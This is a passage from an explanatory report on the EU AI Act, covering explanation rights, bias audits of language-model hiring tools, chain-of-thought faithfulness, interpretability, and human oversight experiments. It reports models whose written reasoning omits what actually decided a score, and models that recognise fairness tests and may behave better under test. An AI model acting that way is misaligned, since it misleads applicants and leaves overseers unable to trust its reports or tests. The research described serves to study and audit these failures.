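All this assumes that applicants read the letter, understand it and act on it. Workshops like those in the Austrian project can show what people want to know, but to measure whether an explanation works, researchers would have to plant errors in applicants' files and count how many applicants find the errors with each kind of letter.

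### What consumer groups and companies want

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, asks the EU for guidelines on Article 86. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short, fixed time if they think they owe no explanation. It also wants a two-step process in which people first get an explanation and can then use it to complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. If guidelines prove insufficient, BEUC would consider a change to the law.

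Requiring reasons when a request for an explanation is refused seems an easy improvement, given how many disputes about scope Article 86 invites. BEUC's standard for the content of explanations is more ambitious, because it wants them to help people identify breaches of the Act, including biased data and ineffective oversight. It argues that a right to complain is worth little to someone who cannot tell whether anything went wrong. That is true, but an individual explanation is a poor way to identify such breaches. Evidence of biased data comes from comparing thousands of cases, which authorities can do but applicants cannot.

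In the court cases, companies were mainly concerned about secrecy. Another concern is that the employees who receive such requests often don't know how to deal with them, particularly when the law is new and has no guidelines, as Hospes and colleagues observe. If a bank answers too briefly, it risks a complaint, but pages of technical detail may fail the Court's test of being concise and intelligible.

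### Giving reasons without opening the model

On one view, Article 86 avoids much of this difficulty because it requires reasons for a decision, which people can give without explaining how the model works. Nizioł's comparison with administrative decisions lends some support to this view. Officials must justify their decisions, but nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains. A loan officer who considered a low score, two short-term jobs and a large existing debt can write down those reasons, even if the scoring model is opaque.

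The view works well when the officer actually weighed the evidence. It fails when the bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, because the score is then the reason, and "your score was too low" does not help the applicant understand the refusal. An officer who makes up a fuller justification afterwards may write a clear letter listing sensible factors that played no part in the result.

The division between the GDPR and the AI Act makes this problem less serious. If the score determines the outcome, the GDPR usually applies and requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, so somebody has to know how the scorer used the data. Article 86 of the AI Act matters most when a person makes a real contribution to the decision, which is also when ordinary reasons are most likely to reflect how it was made. In those cases, a deployer can probably meet Article 86 with current explainability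 techniques or without any, but it is hard to prove that the person's contribution was real.

The CJEU may have to rule on this view. A court in Sofia has asked it what Article 86 entitles a telecom customer to know about an automated calculation, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025). Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the Sofia court also asked whether a court can demand the source code and whether the customer can insist on human review. If Article 86 is about reasons, customers should not need the source code. The article's text contains no right to human review.

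A second case, which EU Law Radar summarises, concerns whether it is enough that an expert verified the AI's result. It should not be, since an expert's assurance that a refusal was correct does not explain the refusal. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thought in May that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86, partly because of timing. The Court may therefore leave both questions unanswered.

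## Systems built on large language models

Credit-scoring systems usually work on tables of numbers, and their providers train them. Recruiters increasingly use tools built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Suppose a software company buys access to such a model, instructs it to compare CVs with a job advert, and sells the ranking tool to employers. Hiring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the software company is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is its deployer. The company that trained the model, called its maker here, has separate duties.

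*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which researchers wrote with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns the Act's technical requirements into 488 questions for the provider of a recruitment tool built on a large language model. The tool extracts information from each CV, scores it against the job and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The provider does not train the model further.

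### What the provider can learn about the training data

The provider can rarely audit the model's training data, because the makers of the most widely used models keep that data secret. Even with access, the provider would struggle to apply the methods used on a loan file, where each borrower has a row and the members of group B can be counted. A language model's training data are largely web text, with no list of people and no record of who did well in a job. It is also unclear what a "representative" collection of such text would contain.

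Under separate rules that have applied since August 2025, the Act requires makers of general-purpose models to disclose some information. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, images, audio or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) and the recruitment paper describe what the makers must supply.

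| Recipient | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training data, on the Commission's template |
| Companies that build on the model | General information about the model, its development and where the data came from (Annex XII) |
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Fuller documentation, including training methods and the reasons for design choices (Annex XI) |

Model makers give the fullest information to the authorities, although the provider of a tool built on the model must show that the tool complies. A voluntary code of practice for model makers largely keeps this arrangement. Article 25(4) requires the model maker and the provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but a small software company has little bargaining power, and the AI Office has yet to publish its template contract terms.

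Makers of free open-source models without systemic risk have to produce only the public summary and a copyright policy. A provider that builds on such a model may therefore get less documentation, but it can run the model on its own computers and examine its inner workings, which makers of closed models rarely allow.

### Whether auditing the other data is enough

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) argues that a company building on a model bought from another company does not normally have to document the model's training data. On this view, the company is responsible for what it controls, such as the data it uses to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and the documents the tool looks up. The recruitment paper applies Article 10 only to the testing data because its tool involves no fine-tuning.

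The article's wording partly supports that approach. The data duties apply only to testing data if a system is developed without techniques that involve training models, and the software company has trained nothing. An authority could reply that somebody trained the model, and that the exception was meant for systems such as hand-written rules. That reply is rather strong on a literal reading, because the exception depends on which techniques were used, not on who used them. But it would require providers to examine data they cannot get, which would in effect ban high-risk systems built on most leading models. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, since they included a provision on cooperation between the two companies.

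A provider can probably satisfy Article 10 by auditing just the fine-tuning and test data, but only if it also tests how the model behaves. The model can rank the women in a set of test CVs too low even when the set is balanced and free of errors.

Employers that build their own tools face the same problem. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its provider. A personnel department that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could take on all of a provider's duties.

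### Testing with paired CVs

Labour economists test employers for discrimination by sending them applications that are identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did the same with 14 language models:

1. They took about 6,000 real American adverts for entry-level jobs.
2. For each advert they invented four candidates, complete with education and work history, and made two copies of each. One copy had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.
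3. They showed the model one copy at a time and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview, yes or no.
4. They compared the two answers in each of the 24,024 pairs.

GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

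The gap understates how often a name matters, because effects in opposite directions cancel out.

| Model | Pairs in which the name changed the decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.8% | 2.1 points for White names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 3.0 points for Black names |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3% | 0.7 points for Black names |

Llama gave different answers for about one in seven pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names. Some of these differences may be due to the particular names rather than race. But if a tool rejects someone because of the ethnic origin their name suggests, that looks like direct discrimination under EU law, and favouring someone else for the same reason does not change that.

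Small tests cannot reliably detect gaps of this size. The margin of error on GPT-3.5's gap was about 0.3 points. With 500 pairs and the same share of differing answers, it would be about 2.1 points, as large as the gap itself.

Paired tests use invented candidates, so the provider needs no sensitive data about real people. However, they can miss indirect discrimination. A tool that marks down career breaks may put women at a disadvantage, but it will give the same score to two copies of a CV with the same career break. To find this kind of discrimination, someone still has to compare shortlisting rates among real applicants.

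### How far results depend on the prompt

A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, called the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used short prompts that warned against discrimination, and found almost no gap between the acceptance rates of Black and White job candidates. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates 6–9 points more often than White ones. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

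Newer models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models rated candidates, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Two rewordings of the instructions made no detectable difference in hiring. However, candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings, which was at least comparable to the largest effect of race.

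This is encouraging, but the prompts were minimal and each field had only 12 basic profiles. The study left out the kind of company descriptions that had produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's work, so it does not show that a tool with a long, realistic prompt would pass.

Results also depend on what the model is asked. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Estimates for the male versions were 1.0–2.8% higher on average, depending on the model and the role it was told to play. Much of the difference came from words they had added to the CVs, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test that changed only the name, title and pronouns, the male versions still got higher estimates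 from three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter. A tool could therefore favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when suggesting pay.

The job advert can also affect a model's scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that anyone can download. The models gave women lower scores for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive". The job titles changed along with the wording, for example from Regional Director to Patient Care Coordinator, so the type of job may explain part of the effect.

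Telling a model to ignore names does not reliably prevent bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in a Japanese company, five models still favoured women when given this instruction. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, but may not be enough when CVs contain more clues to a person's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research showing that nine models could still infer people's identity from the prose of anonymised CVs. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who mentioned a historically Black college.

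It is hard for the provider to certify the tool permanently because employers supply part of the prompt. The provider should test the tool with its actual instructions and a range of real adverts and company descriptions, and repeat the tests whenever the model's maker updates the model. It should also check intermediate steps, such as the CV summaries that models write. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks for name bias in these summaries, where unusual cases can have effects that averages miss. A provider selling in Europe also needs to test with names and languages that suit its market, since most of these audits use American racial categories.

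### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The CV tool might write that a candidate has six years of relevant experience but has never managed anyone, and therefore scores 6 out of 10. The score may have depended on something else, even though these steps look like an explanation that could be given to a rejected applicant.

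*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists what faithful reasoning requires. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, and the account must include every important cause. The paper also calls for sound logic. It describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. An analysis of the model's internal activity found that it partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

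Researchers often measure such omissions by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 exam questions to 12 reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Each question appeared once without a hint and six times with different hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those cases. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

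A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, and a recruiter may never see the preliminary reasoning. These figures are rough, since Young found that the overall rate could shift by 12.9 percentage points depending on how the answers were classified. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem.

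The evidence from hiring and lending is more directly relevant and worse. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning mentioned neither characteristic in any of the 63 cases.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates the search for such omissions. The software reads a few applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it, and submits both to the model. It reports the factor if it significantly changes decisions but the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the changed decisions. In a test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points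 more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. The software left many other factors out of its results because the reasoning did cite them.

Written reasoning may be more faithful when the task is hard. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and concludes that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task. A model may need written steps to solve a long calculation, but it can score a CV without them and still produce a plausible justification.

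A provider with access to the model can check this for its own tool. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes blocking the model's access to either the prompt or the reasoning and comparing the answers. If the tool gives the same score with the reasoning blocked, the reasoning was probably not needed. If the score changes when the model can see only the reasoning, something in the CV affected the score without appearing in the reasoning.

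### Looking inside the model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers until it can predict the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they produce the answer. A common approach, circuit tracing, would work like this on the CV tool:

1. Train a second program to rewrite the activations as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one thing, such as management experience.
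2. Use the features to build a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the original.
3. Run one CV through the replacement and draw a graph of which words activated which features, and how much each feature contributed to the score.
4. Work out what each feature means, usually by reading texts that activate it.
5. Change a feature in the original model and see whether the score changes as the graph predicts.

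*WASD* (2026) describes Anthropic's version of the method. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses such graphs to look for written reasoning that does not match the model's internal calculation. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated step 4, which people used to do by hand, and found groups of features that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful advice.

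The last step matters most because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a common causal test, in which researchers take an activation from one run and insert it into another. Suppose the tool gives a CV 62 points under a woman's name and 70 under a man's. If inserting one activation from the man's run raises the woman's score to 68, that activation accounts for 6 points of the 8-point gap. Activations can interact, so their separate effects may not add up to 8. A complete account would require testing every combination, and 30 components have more than a billion combinations.

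There is no accepted figure for how much of a language model's overall behaviour these methods explain. Each graph covers a single prompt and describes an approximation of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform such feature dictionaries.

For one narrow behaviour, the results can be much better. Karvonen and Marks looked for the "direction" in a model's activations that separates texts about one group from texts about another, and then neutralised it:

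new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If texts about women average 4 along the direction and texts about men average 2, the edit moves every CV to 3 and changes nothing else. The researchers made this edit for race and sex in every layer of Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Gaps of up to 11 points fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was their college, although the researchers found the directions using artificial texts about invented people. An earlier attempt by other researchers, on smaller models, removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly with new prompts.

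This kind of edit could be an appropriate measure against bias under Article 10. It treats every applicant the same way and needs no record of anyone's ethnic origin. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a provider that rents a closed model cannot use it without the developer's help.

### What this can supply for Articles 13 and 86

Behavioural tests supply most of what an employer needs to interpret the tool's ranking under Article 13. The provider can report in the instructions how accurate the tool is, how names affect its scores, and which kinds of prompt widened the gaps. The tool's written reasoning is also useful if recruiters check its claims, for example by looking in the CV to see whether the candidate has six years of experience. The instructions should warn recruiters that the reasoning may omit whatever decided the score. A graph of internal features would mean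 little to a recruiter, though the provider could use one to investigate a suspicious result.

When a rejected applicant asks for an explanation under Article 86, the recruiter's own reasons are enough if the recruiter really made the decision. If the employer automatically rejected everyone below a certain rank, it might paste the tool's reasoning into a letter. The letter would be clear and might satisfy a narrow reading of Article 86, but the employer would have no good evidence that it gave the real reasons. That is a serious weakness where the GDPR also applies, because the explanation must then cover the principles "actually applied".

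The employer would do better to change the CV and run the tool again. If adding a forklift licence moves the applicant from 19th place to 4th, the missing licence mattered. The employer should repeat the test several times, because language models can answer the same request differently, and keep the other CVs in the same order, because position can affect the ranking. This method works with a closed model. It produces a counterfactual explanation, which covers only the changes the employer tried.

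### Behaviour or mechanism

Some argue that behavioural testing is enough. Discrimination law is about how people are treated, and economists have for decades identified biased employers from their behaviour alone. Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden factors in closed models using only the models' answers. A provider can also repeat a behavioural test after every update, whereas it might have to redo an internal analysis from scratch.

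The opposing view is that nobody can test every prompt. The models that Karvonen and Marks studied passed simple tests but failed when a company description was added to the prompt, and another employer's description may have an effect that nobody has tested for. Editing a model's internals to remove information about race should work whatever the prompt. Barez and colleagues add that some shortcuts don't appear in a model's written reasoning, even when that reasoning is coherent, so only examining the model's internals can reveal them.

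A model might also behave better when the prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what their requests had been for. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time and ranked the candidates equal every time. The equal rankings are weak evidence that the models were responding to the test, because they also ranked the candidates equal every time when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. Careful test design can therefore address much of this objection.

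The arguments for inspecting a model's internals best support combining inspection with behavioural tests. Internal analysis can suggest what to test and supply a remedy that holds up across prompts, but researchers still judge the remedy by its effect on decisions. Karvonen and Marks knew that their edit had worked because the interview rates moved closer together. If only an inspection of the mechanism could satisfy the law, no current language model would pass, because nobody can yet fully explain how one reaches its answers. Articles 10, 13 and 86 do not require such an explanation. For the CV tool's provider, large behavioural tests under realistic conditions are the essential evidence. The ability to inspect an open model's internals is a good reason to choose one if it ranks candidates about as well as a closed model.

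## Whether human overseers catch a system's errors

Some errors in a CV-screening tool or credit scorer will appear only in use, however carefully the provider tests it. The AI Act relies on human overseers to catch them. Experiments with doctors, teachers, recruiters and bankers show roughly how often overseers succeed.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable human overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies this list to a loan officer who oversees the credit scorer.

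| Ability | At the bank | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot malfunctions | The officer knows that scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories, and notices if refusals suddenly double | The officer sees single files, not totals |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The officer knows that people tend to go along with a score | Knowing about a tendency may not weaken it |
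| Interpret the output correctly | The officer reads 0.7 as a 70% chance of repayment | The officer takes 0.7 as a verdict on the person |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The officer can lend to someone who scored 0.45 | A manager questions every override |
| Stop the system | The officer can switch the scorer off | Nobody has time to assess applications by hand |

An officer could have all these abilities and still miss most of the scorer's errors. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but does not define the word. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) takes effective oversight to mean human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". On that definition, a bank needs evidence that its decisions are better with the officer than without, as well as a trained officer and a working override button.

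### Seeing the error, and having the power and a reason to act

Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for an effective overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). As Faas, Kerstan and colleagues explain in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for instance), and want to do the job properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues turned these conditions into a practical framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), after a seminar for researchers from law, psychology and computer science.

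To see an error, the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. How hard this is depends on the task. A police officer can compare a machine's transcript of an interview with the recording, and *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* recommends human review for verifying transcripts. A loan officer can't check a credit score this way, because its accuracy depends on whether the applicant will repay over the next few years. The loan officer can spot an income with an extra zero, but most of the scoring system's errors probably concern applicants whose files are accurate but whose repayment differs from that of similar applicants.

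Overseers' power to act depends partly on having enough time. Faas and colleagues gave people with experience in the subject 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses.

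Overseers' incentives to correct errors are easy to overlook. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. In lending, if an officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank's records show who approved the loan, but nobody finds out if the officer leaves a good payer refused. A cautious officer therefore has little reason to approve any of the 760 good payers whom the credit scorer turns down.

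Gaube and colleagues also separate the oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone watches combined results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. Detecting discrimination can require systemic oversight. Even an attentive officer who reads files one at a time cannot see that the scorer approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B, because the difference shows only in the totals.

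### When overruling the system makes things worse

The credit scorer makes 1,240 wrong decisions in 10,000. Suppose an officer reviews every decision, catches 60% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturns 10% of the right ones:

- Errors caught: 0.60 × 1,240 = 744
- Errors missed: 1,240 − 744 = 496
- New errors: 0.10 × 8,760 = 876
- Errors after review: 496 + 876 = 1,372

The officer catches most of the scorer's errors but still leaves the bank with 132 more errors than it started with, because the scorer makes about seven right decisions for every wrong one, and even a low rate of mistaken overrides adds many new ones. An officer who catches 60% of the errors reduces the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than 744 / 8,760, or about 8.5%, of the correct decisions.

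Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, the general readiness to intervene. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formula for sensitivity:

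d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors the officer catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions the officer overturns, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For this officer, d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. An officer who guessed would have a d′ of zero.

An officer with the same sensitivity could do better by intervening less often. The ideal officer overturns a decision only if the evidence in the file is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one:

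β = (right decisions / wrong decisions) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Each cost includes the benefit the officer would have gained by handling the case correctly. If the two costs are equal, β is 8,760 / 1,240, or about 7. In the standard model, where the evidence for right and wrong decisions follows two normal curves of equal width, the officer would then catch only 31% of the errors and overturn 2% of the correct decisions.

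The bank could also limit what the officer reviews. Of the 2,680 refusals, 28% are wrong, compared with 7% of the 7,320 approvals.

| Review | Errors caught | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,240 |
| All decisions, officer intervenes readily | 744 | 876 | 1,372 |
| All decisions, officer needs strong evidence | 380 | 181 | 1,041 |
| Refusals only, officer intervenes readily | 456 | 192 | 976 |

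The officer who is quick to intervene helps when reviewing refusals but does harm when reviewing approvals. These figures rest on the assumption that the officer is equally good at spotting errors in both, which a bank would have to test.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. The officer in the second row would be worth having if catching an error did at least 1.2 times as much good as introducing one did harm. Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider could reasonably give more weight to catching an unlawfully discriminatory refusal than to avoiding a bad loan. Still, the arithmetic helps explain why, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, reports, people working with an AI system rarely achieve better outcomes than the system alone.

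### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's own Joint Research Centre tested whether human decision-makers prevent a system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in three stages:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people played the part of applicants. As a stand-in for work, they added up numbers for five minutes. As a stand-in for a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.
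2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

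The advice gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, which the researchers calculated with LIME. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The interface showed these preferences, for instance with two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female". The researchers also told the professionals that relying on a generic model might lead them to discriminate.

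Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they followed it only loosely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than the professionals who had no AI, and they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory models as the fair ones.

The advice nevertheless influenced whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they discriminated against women. For nationality, the generic models led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair models did not reduce the existing bias. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with AI as without it. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer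 Italian ones.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these professionals suffered less from automation bias than from its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. This is awkward for the Act because they ignored much of the useful advice and still let the discriminatory part affect their decisions.

The sample was large and had relevant experience, but the task was a game with small stakes. Participants compared strangers on six characteristics, and they had no employer to answer to and no chance to ask questions. They also made choices with advice rather than checking a finished decision for faults. Even the fair models used age, which EU law protects in employment, so "fair" here means only that they did not use gender or nationality.

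In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says human oversight alone is insufficient and recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes.

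### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Evidence from real recruitment is more favourable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. The recruiter could look through the list before searching the database, or search unaided. The search results hid names, photos and gender.

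Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women who made it onto a list of candidates by the share of available men who did. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio below 1 means women were under-represented.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, if contacted automatically | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.85 |
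| – of these, people from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – of these, people from the recruiter's own search | 0.88 |

Recruiters chose when to consult the list, often according to how difficult the job looked, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the jobs and not the AI. A comparison within the same jobs is more reliable. Where recruiters consulted the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top candidates and 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the list, so recruiters seem to have corrected part of the imbalance.

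But the parity ratio does not show whether recruiters contacted the best candidates, and Jobindex does not know whom employers hired. Kaya and Bogers also had to infer many people's gender from their first names, although the trends held when they used only self-reported genders.

These recruiters did better than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment because they could search for candidates the AI had missed, whereas the professionals could only pick one of two people. The recruiters also spent more effort on the people they eventually contacted, and the ratio rose with each step, from 0.73 for CVs they viewed to 0.78 for those they clicked on and 0.85 for people they contacted. When recruiters used the list, the ratios also improved over the 27 months, possibly because the recruiters learned where the AI was weak. These results suggest that oversight works better as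 part of a job people already do well than as a separate task of approving outputs.

### How automation bias shows itself

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. A loan officer might confirm a system's unjustified refusal, or overlook a forged payslip because the system gave the applicant a high score.

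Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI system malfunctions. They asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the system's help. They told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, then lowered its accuracy with each successive block of ten recordings.

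In the first block, the system was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and the physicians were right 58% of the time, so they followed 42% of the wrong recommendations. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether they had noticed any changes, 37.5% said yes.

The decline was faster and steeper than in most real failures, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong image. A slow drift in a credit scorer would probably be harder to notice. Still, the physicians did better than the system in the three blocks where it was unreliable, although they would have done even better by ignoring it.

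The direction of an error can also affect whether people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, which the teachers could tell from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI system had.

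When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the fair mark. Those who thought it came from an AI system ended up about 0.3 points further away, a 22% larger gap. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. If loan officers behave the same way, they will be less likely to correct a machine's unfair refusals than a colleague's, and refusals are the decisions applicants most need checked. The experiment involved one mark per teacher and no real student, so it gives a reason to test loan officers but doesn't establish how they would behave.

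The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A bank that requires a written justification for overriding the scorer, but not for agreeing with it, discourages corrections by adding extra work in the same way.

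Better systems can make people less attentive. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a better one. Dell'Acqua calls this loss of attention "falling asleep at the wheel". A provider that improves its scoring system may therefore make overseers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

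### Whether explanations help

Explaining a system's advice to overseers does not always help them catch its errors. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

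The explanations improved people's decisions overall, mainly by making them more willing to agree with advice that was right more often than they thought. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. By the formula above, sensitivity was about 0.3 with or without explanations, which is close to guessing. The explanations therefore did not help people catch wrong outputs, which is an overseer's job under Article 14.

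*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. For example, if the explanation is that a missed payment on 3 March lowered an applicant's score, a loan officer can look up the payment and may find that it belongs to someone else. If the explanation is only that income contributed +0.075, the officer has nothing to check, and the number may make the score seem more trustworthy than it is.

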